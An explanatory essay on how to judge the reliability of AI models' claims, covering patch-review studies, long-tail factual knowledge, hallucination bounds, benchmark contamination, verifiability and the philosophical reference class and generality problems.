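A single piece of work can also be partly checked. A programmer who submits a patch (a proposed change to a program) in effect claims that the new code does what it should, that it breaks nothing else, and that others can maintain it. Automated tests mainly check whether the code behaves correctly.

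METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares such tests with human review. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. The model's patches passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff then closely read 15 of the patches, including four that had passed every test, and judged that none could be added to the projects without changes.

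| Problem | Among 11 patches that failed the tests | Among 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Patches that passed the tests were more likely to have a working main function, as expected, but other problems were about as common in them as in patches that failed. So in this small sample, passing the tests was little evidence about the qualities they didn't check. METR estimated that the four patches that passed would need 26 minutes of repairs on average, about a third of the time the original work took. None of the 15 patches was fit to merge, but a sample this small is compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%.

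In a larger follow-up with better judges (METR, 2026), four maintainers of three well-known Python projects reviewed 296 patches from five models without knowing whether an AI or a person had written each one. The patches were for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that scores patches by automated tests. On average, the models passed the tests on roughly 56% of the tasks, but the maintainers would have merged their patches on only about 21%, a gap of 34.9 points.

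Some of that gap reflects how strict or inconsistent the maintainers were. METR also showed them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 0.68, which narrowed the gap to about 24 points. By this measure, around half of the patches that passed the tests were still not good enough to merge. The correction assumes that maintainers reject good patches at the same rate whoever wrote them, and that they never approve bad ones.

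The tests rarely rejected valid patches. The maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 of the tasks and found a valid one in only one case. They objected to some of the patches that had passed because of poor style, and to others because they broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the original problem. The 24 points therefore overstate the shortfall for someone who only wants to know whether the code works.

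METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review. The most recent model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may do better. Merge rates may have improved more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but the difference mostly disappeared when METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release. A widening gap would not be surprising, since AI developers train models on tasks that a program can score.

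Both comparisons also had to use tasks with good tests. METR warned in 2025 that such tasks may be more clearly defined than most programming work, because a developer can write thorough tests only after deciding exactly what the code should do. Even the merge rates may be too high for work that is less clearly defined.

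## Why checkable claims tend to be familiar to trained models

A question that is hard to answer from scratch can be easy for a language model whose training included the answer. Claims that people can check are more likely to be familiar from training. People can often check a claim because somebody has written down the answer, and developers train models on written text. Where a program can check the answers to a kind of task, developers can also use that program to train models on the task by rewarding correct answers.

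Some checkable claims are unfamiliar to trained models. A person can check a model's claims about the shops on their own street by walking down it, even if hardly anyone has written about those shops.

### Common facts and rare ones

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) studied models whose training text was public. For trivia questions, such as which city the poet Dante was born in, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer (Dante and Florence). BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters (its adjustable internal numbers), answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did.

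People who had the source text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't simply harder, though having less to read may partly explain the result. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many documents, but barely changed on those that had few, which the first model had mostly got wrong anyway. The second model also had about 30% less text to learn from, which made it slightly worse in general but can't explain why the loss was so much larger for well-documented questions.

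They also found that facts rare in one large collection of text were usually rare in the others, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. A second model trained on a different collection is therefore likely to be weak on the same obscure facts.

These models are now very old, and newer ones know many more rare facts. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) includes questions about facts people seldom mention online, such as how many goals Sun Jihai scored in the Premier League. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 63.5% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 81.4%, and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro about 90% in a single run. Because models agree so often on common facts, *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) built a harder test by looking for questions in web text that developers normally filter out.

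Performance still depends on familiarity, though. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics, and scored each reference from 0 to 1 for being real, accurate and relevant. Almost every model did better on topics with more published work. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best of them, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million publications, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32.

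Those two topics are the extremes, and naming ten references is harder when only 32 exist. Across all 24 topics, DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores had almost no correlation with the amount published on each topic (0.02). Smith and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, since most of the model's references were correct whatever the topic. For the best models, familiarity may matter mainly on very obscure subjects.

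### The rare facts nobody can look up

Very obscure subjects are also the hardest to study. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write about rivers, natural disasters and car models, then compared each statement with Wikipedia. Depending on the category, Wikipedia supported 74% to 88% of the statements about the most popular subjects and 50% to 63% of those about the least popular.

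Some of that gap comes from the checking. The method, a version of FActScore, counts unsupported statements as wrong, and articles on unpopular subjects are short, so they support fewer statements. When Braslavski and colleagues let the checker use other Wikipedia pages too, the gap for rivers narrowed from 24 points to 13. They also had to leave out the most obscure subjects because there was nothing to check them against. Their starting database lists 426,449 rivers, but only 17,783 have an English Wikipedia article longer than a stub, so even the "rare" rivers in the study are among the best-documented 4%.

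*LLMpedia* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about obscure subjects. It had GPT-5 mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles and sampled 1,000 of them at random. Wikipedia covered 567 of the subjects, and web searches found usable evidence on 311 of the other 433.

| Subjects | Statements supported | Contradicted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 567 covered by Wikipedia, checked against it | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
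| 311 absent from Wikipedia, checked against the web | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

The figures in *LLMpedia* don't establish its conclusion that the model produces no more falsehoods about obscure subjects and that checkers just can't find evidence for the model's accurate claims. If the model gives a false date for when a village priest took up his post, a search is unlikely to find a page with a different date, so the claim counts as unsettled rather than contradicted. Accuracy on those 311 subjects could be anywhere from 58% to 99%, and the other 122 subjects had no usable evidence.

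### Why a model errs on facts it has not seen

Limited memory explains some errors on rare facts. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that other errors would remain even if a model had unlimited memory and its training text contained no falsehoods. Their result applies to base models, which have only been trained to predict text, and concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which can't be worked out from any rule.

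Suppose a model trains on ten million true statements of people's birthdays, and two million of them are each the only statement of that person's birthday.

1. Estimate how often a new birthday statement from the same source would concern someone the model has not seen. To do this, remove one training statement at random and look for the same person's birthday among the rest. It will be missing only if the removed statement was the sole one about that person, which happens 20% of the time. So about 20% of new statements will be about unseen people. This is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing.
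2. Assume that the model is calibrated, which means that the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements occur in real text. It must then put about 20% of its probability on birthdays that are absent from its training text.
3. The model has no way to tell which of those absent birthdays are true. Each unseen person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so nearly all of the 20% goes to false statements.

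When this model writes birthdays, about 20% of them will therefore be wrong. Kalai and Vempala's exact bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300*F*/*H* − 7/√*n*.

Here *F* is the number of true facts, *H* the number of similar false statements and *n* the number of training statements. For birthdays, *F*/*H* is 1/364, so the third term is 82 percentage points and the bound is uninformative. The bound is useful for facts with far more false alternatives, such as who ate what for lunch, where and why. Kalai and Vempala suggest that half of all posts about such lunches might be the only record of the meal, in which case a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it described.

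Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Their version does work for birthdays:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *s* is the share of training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once, *E* is the number of wrong answers to each question, *N* is the number of examples and δ is the miscalibration. With *s* = 20%, *E* = 364 and *N* = 10 million, the error rate is at least 20 − 0.5 − 4.2, or 15.3%, for a perfectly calibrated model. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model can get the rate down to about 20.4%, so the best achievable figure lies between the two.

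If the model has memorised its training text, all of its errors about birthdays concern people who do not appear in that text. A user who checked the birthdays against the training documents would find no mistakes, because he could look up only the people who appear in them.

#### What the bound assumes

The bound assumes that the training text is true, that unseen statements are about equally likely to be true, and that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. False statements in real text would tend to raise the error rate. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without a further assumption about how probable the unseen facts are, the original bound becomes uninformative once the training set is large enough relative to the number of possible unseen statements. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested whether the bound works as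 an exact formula and found that the coefficients varied widely with model type, size and data, so the bound is better read as a lower limit.

The statistical bound leaves many errors unexplained. There is no statistical reason for a model to get a fact wrong after seeing it ten times, yet BLOOM missed about three quarters of questions about such facts. Kalai and Vempala expected academic references to appear often enough in training that the bound would not apply to them, and suggested limited capacity as one reason models invent them anyway. The results of Smith and colleagues fit that suggestion. The papers that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model could recall less famous work.

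These errors also need not survive later training, because a model can avoid them by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for that response. On such a benchmark, a model with a 10% chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. They propose that test instructions state how confident a model should be before it answers and set a matching penalty for wrong answers, such as nine points off if it should answer only when more than 90% confident.

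### When the test is in the training data

The extreme case of familiarity is contamination, where the training data contains test questions or their answers. A model can then pass a check by recalling the answer. SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark whose patches METR showed to maintainers, is vulnerable to contamination because its 500 tasks come from public projects whose human-written fixes are online.

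OpenAI's audit *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) looked for signs that models recalled the benchmark's tasks. GPT-5 questioned three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach when its questions revealed nothing. All three models recalled details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced a task's description and fix, including the line numbers, when given only the task's identification number. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word.

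OpenAI also had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The rate for all 500 tasks may be much lower, since this sample left out the ones o3 solved reliably. Often the tests rejected correct code, for example because they required a function name that the task description never mentioned. Passing such a test suggests recall, since a programmer could hardly guess the name from the description alone.

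GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the task description did not explicitly require and that the software's developers had added around the version the task came from. If recall explained all 31 successes, it would account for about six points on a 100-point score. But OpenAI did not say how many tasks were contaminated, so nobody can work out the full effect from the audit.

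OpenAI asked models the same questions about a newer set of tasks, SWE-bench Pro, and found fewer and milder signs of recall. No model reproduced a complete fix. This comparison measures recall rather than accuracy. Lower accuracy on the newer tasks could mean that models had memorised the old ones or that the new ones are harder. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, which would also lower scores. The deletion experiment by Kandpal and colleagues is better controlled because it used the same questions with and without the relevant documents.

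### Tasks that a program can score

Reward training can make a model good at a kind of task even if it has never seen the particular question. In a 2025 essay, the AI researcher Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, claimed that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". This "verifier's law", as he calls it, also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. By verifiable he means five things:

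- people agree on what a good solution is;
- checking one takes seconds;
- many can be checked at once;
- the check tracks quality closely;
- it can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy similarly argues that a model needs to be able to start the task afresh, make many attempts, and have each attempt scored automatically. Where this is impossible, he thinks, developers must rely on imitation or hope that skills carry over from other tasks. Both men expect uneven progress, with AI far ahead on puzzles, mathematics and code.

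These arguments concern what a developer can check during training, which may differ from what a user can check later. Wei notes that an answer key makes a hard competition problem trivial to mark. A user without the key may be unable to check the answer, even though reward training has made the model good at such problems. Conversely, a user may know whether a model's summary of yesterday's meeting is right, even though no program could score it.

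As evidence, Wei notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he says that benchmarks without his first four properties would struggle to become popular. The list of solved benchmarks therefore contains few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. Wei also cites AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates candidate solutions and keeps those that score well, on problems such as fitting 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. This example shows how useful a good check is, but it doesn't show how badly a system would do without one.

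*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) reports that on mathematics benchmarks where progress had levelled off, the best scores were nearly perfect, while most writing benchmarks had levelled off well below the maximum. Majumdar argues that the gap arises because a request for a poem doesn't determine the right output the way a mathematical problem does. He measures this by the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the prompt removes. If eight outputs were equally likely to be wanted and the prompt narrows them to two, it has supplied two of the three bits needed, and reliability can't exceed two thirds. The benchmark scores are compatible with both this explanation and one based on familiarity, and both could be true.

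#### Whether the training carries over

The second route would be less of a problem for a user who judges a model by its mathematics if reward training on mathematics also improved answers that no program can score. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model with 4 billion parameters. They trained each copy on 5,000 prompts with the same method, varying only the type of prompt and the source of the reward. The reward came either from comparing the final answer with a known one or from a reward model, which imitates human preferences without using an answer key.

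| Training | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | GPQA (science) | AlpacaEval (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, known answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Several subjects, known answers | 77.6 | 84.2 | 38.9 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 49.0 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

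The two chat columns give the percentage of contests the model won against a fixed opponent. Training on mathematics with known answers improved chat 45% as much as chat training did on AlpacaEval and 71% as much on Arena-Hard. More data of the same kind may not close the gap with chat training, since a model that other researchers trained on 46 times as many questions with known answers won only 30% of its contests on AlpacaEval.

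The bottom row fits poorly with the verifier's law. Chat training used no answer keys, but it improved mathematics and code about as much as mathematics training did. Training with known answers gave only a small advantage on the hardest competition problems. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned to recognise correct reasoning. Leading developers train far larger models for much longer, so automatic checks may help them more than they did here.

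The main limitation for judging uncheckable claims is that the chat scores measure preference. Another language model picked the winner of each contest, and a fluent false answer can win. The study shows that some of the benefit carries over to open-ended answers, but not that those answers became more accurate. Mathematics training made no difference to the score on GPQA, where the answers are known.

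Developers are also building rewards for work that has no answer key. *Writing-Zero* (2025) trains a model to compare two pieces of creative writing, then uses that model's choices as the reward for training another. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tries to learn a reward that identifies expert writing, because models trained without a reliable reward tend to produce fluent but low-quality text. If such methods work, models will practise many more kinds of task, but a high reward will mean only that a grader preferred the answer.

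### What web search changes

Many AI systems now search the web before they answer. This helps most with facts that people have recorded but that appeared too rarely in training for the model to learn. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy depended much less on how often a fact appeared in training when a search supplied a relevant document. A mild dependence remained because searches worked somewhat less well for rare facts. *RPDR* (2026), a paper on improving such searches, notes that models relying on memory tend to confuse rare facts with more popular ones.

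Search can cause a similar confusion. Braslavski and colleagues count eight Colorado Rivers on English Wikipedia, and a system that finds the wrong one can give a well-sourced answer about a river in another country.

A search can't find a claim that nobody has written down. If an exporter asks how a particular customer will react to a price rise, a search may find articles about price rises in general, but the model has to work out the rest. The system can look up tariffs and exchange rates, so the exporter's record of its answers about them is mostly evidence of how well it finds and reads pages.

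Search also makes the user's checks less independent. If he looks up an answer on the web, he may find the same page the model used, and a mistake on that page will then pass the check.

### Testing for familiarity

A user can sort the claims he has checked by how much people have written about them, measured by the number of pages that mention both parts of a claim, such as a composer and the town where she died. Kandpal and colleagues found that when the two parts of a fact rarely appeared together, counting mentions of only one part did not predict accuracy. Suppose the model is right on 57 of 60 well-documented claims (95%) and 42 of 60 obscure ones (70%). That gap is too large to be chance, but the obscure questions might be harder for everyone. To test this, he can give another person the relevant documents and have her answer both sets of questions. If she does equally well on both,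 familiarity is the likelier explanation.

The number of pages that mention a fact is only a rough guide to whether a model has learned it. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked a small model through its training on a known collection of text. The model learned some facts that had appeared ten times or fewer and forgot others that had appeared more than a thousand times.

Another test is to change a familiar question so that the stock answer becomes wrong. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game-show host who knows where the prize is opens a losing door, and the contestant should switch to the remaining one. If the host opens a door at random and it happens to be a losing one, switching makes no difference. A model that still recommends switching is probably repeating the familiar solution. The user should try many such changes, since one mistake could have another cause.

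An evaluator can also turn off web search, give the model the opening of a document and ask for the rest, as OpenAI did with its programming tasks. A long word-for-word match shows that the model was trained on the text. The lack of a match is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because a model can learn a fact without learning the wording. Unpublished problems and questions about future events make this check unnecessary, but the problems take longer to prepare and the questions take longer to settle.

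None of these tests detects whether a model has practised a whole type of task. To detect that, the user needs tasks that he can judge himself but that are hard to score with a program. A lawyer could ask the model for the main risk in each of 40 contracts she knows well, then compare the results with 40 calculations of interest or notice periods from the same contracts. She should write down her own answers before reading the model's explanations, and mark both sets herself.

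## Choosing the class of claims by which to judge a source

The lawyer can grade a model separately on contract risks and on notice periods, but it isn't obvious how finely she should divide the claims. Suppose a pharmacist asks a model whether a patient can take two rarely used drugs together. The model answers, without searching the web, that one drug slows the breakdown of the other. The pharmacist can find no study of the two drugs together. The model's claim belongs to many classes, and the model has a different track record in each (the figures are invented).

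| Class of claims | Checked | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the model's claims | 5,000 | 4,600 | 92% |
| Medical claims | 600 | 528 | 88% |
| Claims about drugs | 150 | 123 | 82% |
| Claims about rarely used drugs | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| Claims about two rarely used drugs taken together | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Claims made without a web search | 1,000 | 780 | 78% |
| Claims about two rarely used drugs taken together, made without a web search | 0 | 0 | none |

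If the pharmacist acts only on claims that are at least 80% likely to be right, he should act on this one according to the first three rows but not the fourth or sixth. The rows differ only in the class of claims used to judge this one.

### The reference class problem

A reference class is the set of claims whose accuracy someone uses to judge a particular claim, and the difficulty of choosing one is the reference class problem. The logician John Venn gave an early example in 1866. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with consumption. Both statistics apply to a consumptive Englishman, so whether a doctor should send him there depends on which one the doctor uses.

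The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This rules out the top row of the table, since narrower classes have plenty of checks. But the pharmacist's estimate is 82% if "reliable" means at least 100 checks, and 65% if it means at least 20. The rule also doesn't help choose between classes that overlap without either containing the other, such as Venn's Englishmen and consumptives, or claims about drugs and claims made without a search. The accuracy on drug claims and the accuracy on claims made without a search don't determine the accuracy on claims that belong to both classes.

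Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects versions of all the main interpretations of probability, including the subjectivist one, though people often think it affects only those who define probability as a frequency. A subjectivist can avoid it by allowing any consistent set of probabilities, but then the pharmacist can't use the theory for guidance. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that calling a patient's probability a degree of belief doesn't settle which objective facts should constrain that belief. Exchangeability doesn't remove the choice either, because the pharmacist chooses the third row when he judges the new claim exchangeable with the 150 checked claims about drugs.

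### The generality problem

Philosophers faced the same difficulty when they tried to say what makes a belief justified. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* traces an early version to David Armstrong, who compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a reliable thermometer.

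Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, ask which process has to be reliable. Smith looks out of a window, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple near the house. The chain of events in her eyes and brain happens only once, so it has no success rate. Only a type of process can have one, and this chain belongs to endlessly many types. Forming beliefs by sight is fairly reliable. Judging that a maple is near from a typical view of maple leaves is more reliable. Smith is also identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, the window pane, and that type of process is generally unreliable.

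They argue that a solution must give a general rule instead of picking a type case by case. Picking case by case is like explaining horse races by saying that "the suitable type" of horse wins, and deciding after each race which type was suitable. The rule must also pick types whose reliability plausibly matches how justified the beliefs are. And it can't assume the answer by using a type such as "belief based on adequate evidence".

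Choosing the class after seeing the results measurably distorts a track record. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on every subject, and its seller has ten checks on each of 20 subjects. The chance of a perfect ten on any one subject is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the seller has about a 90% chance of finding at least one subject with a perfect score to advertise.

#### Everyday types

Conee and Feldman find everyday categories such as "careful perception" too numerous and too broad to settle the choice of class. A hasty glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden but not a belief about how many leaves it has. "Answering a medical question" is also too broad, since it covers both questions about aspirin and questions about the pharmacist's obscure pair of drugs.

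Olsson (2016), in *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem*, replies that people agree on types more than Conee and Feldman suppose. Psychologists have found that people tend to call an object a chair, not a piece of furniture or a kitchen chair. A listener who hears "chair" can infer legs, a seat and a back, and learns little more from "kitchen chair". Olsson expects people to describe how beliefs are formed in the same way, so that those who watch Wilma look at a tree in daylight will say that she sees it and will consider seeing reliable.

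Martin Jönsson's *A Reliabilism Built on Cognitive Convergence* (2013) tested this idea. In two experiments, the names people freely chose for ways of forming beliefs supported such a middle level. In a third, judgements of these processes' reliability correlated very strongly with judgements of whether the beliefs were justified. His *Linguistic Convergence in Verbs for Belief-forming Processes* (2015) also found that people converge on verbs, but that the verbs don't form a neat hierarchy like the one for furniture.

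The reliabilist Alvin Goldman raised a difficulty with Olsson's proposal. Seeing is reliable, seeing something partly hidden is not, and seeing something partly hidden is reliable again when the hidden part doesn't matter. In the pharmacist's table, accuracy likewise falls to 65% and then jumps to 100%.

The experiments are good evidence that people's idea of justification is close to their idea of reliability, but they don't show that the types people agree on predict errors well. If everyone described the pharmacist as "asking the chatbot", their agreement would lead him to use the 92% in the top row. Vafa and colleagues found that people could generalise about language models in consistent ways and still be misled about where the models would fail.

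#### Splitting until nothing matters

In 2004, James Beebe proposed a statistical rule for choosing the relevant type of belief-forming process. *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (Dutant and Olsson, 2013) describes the rule in two steps. First, all members of the type must solve the same kind of problem, by the same procedure, in systems with the same basic mental capacities. Second, among the types that meet this condition, Beebe picks the broadest one that cannot be divided into parts with different success rates.

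For the table, the second step would start with claims about drugs, at 82%. Splitting them by how common the drug is gives 65% for rare drugs and 85% (110 out of 130) for the others. If that difference is real, the rule is to use the narrower class. Splitting again by day of the week presumably makes no difference, so "claims about rare drugs made on a Wednesday" is too narrow.

Dutant and Olsson prove that the rule as Beebe stated it can't work. Dividing the 20 checked claims about rare drugs into the 13 right ones and the 7 wrong ones gives parts with success rates of 100% and 0%, so the class must be split. The same goes for every class that contains both right and wrong claims. If the rule selects any class, its success rate is therefore 100% for a true belief and 0% for a false one, and a lucky guess counts as reliable.

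Ignoring small differences doesn't help, because the share of right claims in a mixed class always differs by at least 50 percentage points from that of either its right members or its wrong ones. A better repair comes from Wesley Salmon's work on probability, which Beebe had adapted. It excludes divisions that nobody can make without referring to the outcome. Dutant and Olsson object with a second Smith example, in which Smith calls any tree with biggish leaves a maple. If he happens to be standing among maples, he is very likely to be right. The division "near maples" affects how likely he is to be right and doesn't refer to the outcome, so Salmon's rule allows it, yet Smith's belief is still unjustified.

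This objection counts against a theory of justification but much less against a method for judging a source. The pharmacist wants to know whether the claim is right, so if the model happens to be answering in favourable circumstances, he should take that into account. He also can't sort unchecked claims into right and wrong ones. Under the rule, he therefore needs a class that he can't divide, using what he knows beforehand, into parts with different accuracies, whereas Beebe wanted a class that was uniform in fact, whatever anybody knew.

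Even the pharmacist can't be sure he has found such a class, because no finite amount of data can verify a condition that covers every possible way of dividing the cases (*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, 2025).

#### The evidence behind a belief

In 2006, Juan Comesaña proposed that the relevant type is believing a particular thing on the basis of particular evidence. Smith's type would be "believing that there is a maple nearby because of this visual experience". Matheson (2015), in *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?*, argues that this does not solve the problem and gives reliabilism new unacceptable verdicts. The proposal can go wrong in mathematics, because a theorem is true in all circumstances, so believing it would be a perfectly reliable type however bad the evidence.

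A user can group answers by the evidence behind them, whatever their content. He can then compare answers that rest on a document the model found with answers that rest on nothing he can inspect. The sixth row of the table does this crudely. A finer division would separate answers that their source supports from answers that only cite a source, but someone has to read the sources to make it.

### Everybody's problem

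Reliabilism's critics count the generality problem as a reason to prefer other theories. Bishop (2009), in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem*, replies that any plausible theory has to allow people to rely on methods they know to be reliable. In one of his examples, you know that someone is highly reliable about American history, she tells you that Lincoln was the 16th president, and you believe her. Your belief seems justified because of her record in history. But you were also deferring to whoever was standing closest to you, which is an unreliable way to learn about presidents. Any such theory therefore has to explain why the first description of your method matters and the second doesn't.

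In another example, Sandra, a doctor, has to decide whether a heart attack patient is at high risk of dying within 30 days. She uses a set of rules that has proved more reliable than doctors' own judgement. A patient is at high risk if his lowest systolic blood pressure in the first 24 hours was 91 or lower. Otherwise he is at high risk only if he is older than 62.5 and has an abnormally fast heartbeat.

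Bishop contrasts Sandra with Paula, who balances her chequebook from noon to 4:55, getting a few thousand sums right, and then spends five minutes forming absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. Paula argues that these beliefs are probably true because nearly all the beliefs she formed between noon and five are true. Her class of beliefs has a better record than Sandra's rules. Letting thinkers choose their own class doesn't rule out Paula's argument, since she chose hers. Appealing to simple induction doesn't rule it out either, since she can make the same induction as Sandra.

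Exchangeability explains what is wrong with Paula's argument. She can tell her forecasts from her sums, and she has good reason to expect the forecasts to be less accurate. That reason can't come from her record, which consists of sums because nobody can check her beliefs about her future yet. She has to know from elsewhere that wishful forecasts tend to fail.

Conee (2013) replies in *The specificity of the generality problem* that Bishop's examples pose no such problem for some theories of justification. Even if he is right about justification, someone who judges a source by its success rate still has to decide which successes to count.

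### Relevance against numbers

Statistics offers a way to compare classes, though it needs a number that the pharmacist doesn't have. Let *A* be the model's true accuracy on the kind of claim he cares about, let *A*꜀ be its true accuracy on a broader class, and suppose he has *n* randomly chosen checks from that class. If he uses the rate he finds there as his estimate of *A*, the average squared error is

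(*A*꜀ − *A*)² + *A*꜀(1 − *A*꜀)/*n*.

The first term is the error from using an irrelevant class, and more checks don't reduce it. The second is the error from small numbers of checks. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 70% on claims about two rarely used drugs taken together, and matches the rates in the first table on the broader classes.

| Class used | Error from irrelevance | Error from small numbers | Typical total error |
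|---|---|---|---|
| All claims (5,000 checks) | 22 points | 0.4 points | 22.0 points |
| Medical claims (600) | 18 points | 1.3 points | 18.0 points |
| Claims about drugs (150) | 12 points | 3.1 points | 12.4 points |
| Claims about rarely used drugs (20) | 5 points | 10.7 points | 11.8 points |
| Claims about two rarely used drugs taken together (2) | 0 points | 32.4 points | 32.4 points |

A class of intermediate width is best, but only slightly better than the next broader one. If we had 16 checks on pairs of rare drugs instead of two checks, the narrowest class would be best. A hierarchical model can do better than any single class by giving weight to several.

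The pharmacist can't fill in the second column without knowing the 70% he is trying to estimate. Statisticians avoid this problem with cross-validation. Sandra's rules come from a 1984 book by Leo Breiman and colleagues. Their method divides patients where outcomes differ most, then removes divisions that don't improve predictions for patients it hasn't used. The width of the resulting reference classes depends on how much data there is. The method, like any that uses cross-validation, needs cases with known results.

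*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that purely statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions, though they can't solve it for a single case. Suppose one analyst judges claims by subject and another by whether the model searched the web. For 3,000 claims, the first gives probabilities near 90% and the second near 75%. They check 200 of these at random and find 156 right, or 78%. The first analyst's figures are clearly too high for this group, whatever the merits of sorting by subject, and he should lower them. If they repeat this wherever they disagree about many claims, their average errors shrink. This doesn't tell them whether 78% is the right probability for any particular claim, and it works only if they can check the claims they draw.

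### What the process is when a language model answers

Computer simulations run through more steps than anyone can follow. In 2018, the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed that a scientist can still be justified in believing a simulation's result if a reliable process produced it, a view they call computational reliabilism. Signs of reliability include tests of the program against known solutions and measurements, results that hold up when the assumptions change, a history of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts.

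These are sensible things to ask for, but they work best for a program with a narrow job. A simulation of airflow over a wing answers one kind of question, so its past cases are similar to each other. A language model answers questions about drugs, Roman history and spreadsheets, so the pharmacist has to decide which of its successes to count before he can learn anything from its record. He also learns less than he might expect from testing whether the answer is stable. If he rewords his question 20 times and gets the same answer, the model may be repeating a false sentence from its training text.

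Beebe's first step doesn't identify the process either. At one level of description, all of a model's answers come from the same procedure, the repeated calculation of a likely next piece of text. That description puts all the model's claims in one class. At a finer level, the model may reproduce a statement from its training text for one pair of drugs and extrapolate from similar drugs for another. Dividing the claims this way would probably predict errors well, but the pharmacist can't tell from an answer which process produced it. Language models therefore raise the problem Dutant and Olsson suspected, that words like "procedure" would bring back the generality problem.

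The process may also include more than the model. A company can change the hidden instructions that accompany each question, add a search tool or send difficult questions to a larger model, all under the same product name. If 4,400 of the 5,000 checks were on versions since replaced, only 600 remain for the current one. If the checks on rarely used drugs shrink in the same proportion, they fall from 20 to two or three. The pharmacist can keep the old checks, though some of them are less relevant to the current version, or drop them and get a noisier estimate.

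### The class with no checks

The comparison of classes has so far assumed that the checked claims in each class are a random sample of that class. This assumption is least likely to hold in the narrow classes. Somebody was able to check the model's two claims about pairs of rare drugs because a reference book covers those pairs, and the model may have learned about them from the same book. But the pharmacist asked about a pair for which he can find no study. The class closest to his claim is the class of claims about unstudied pairs. The lack of studies that led him to ask the model is also why no claims in that class have been checked.

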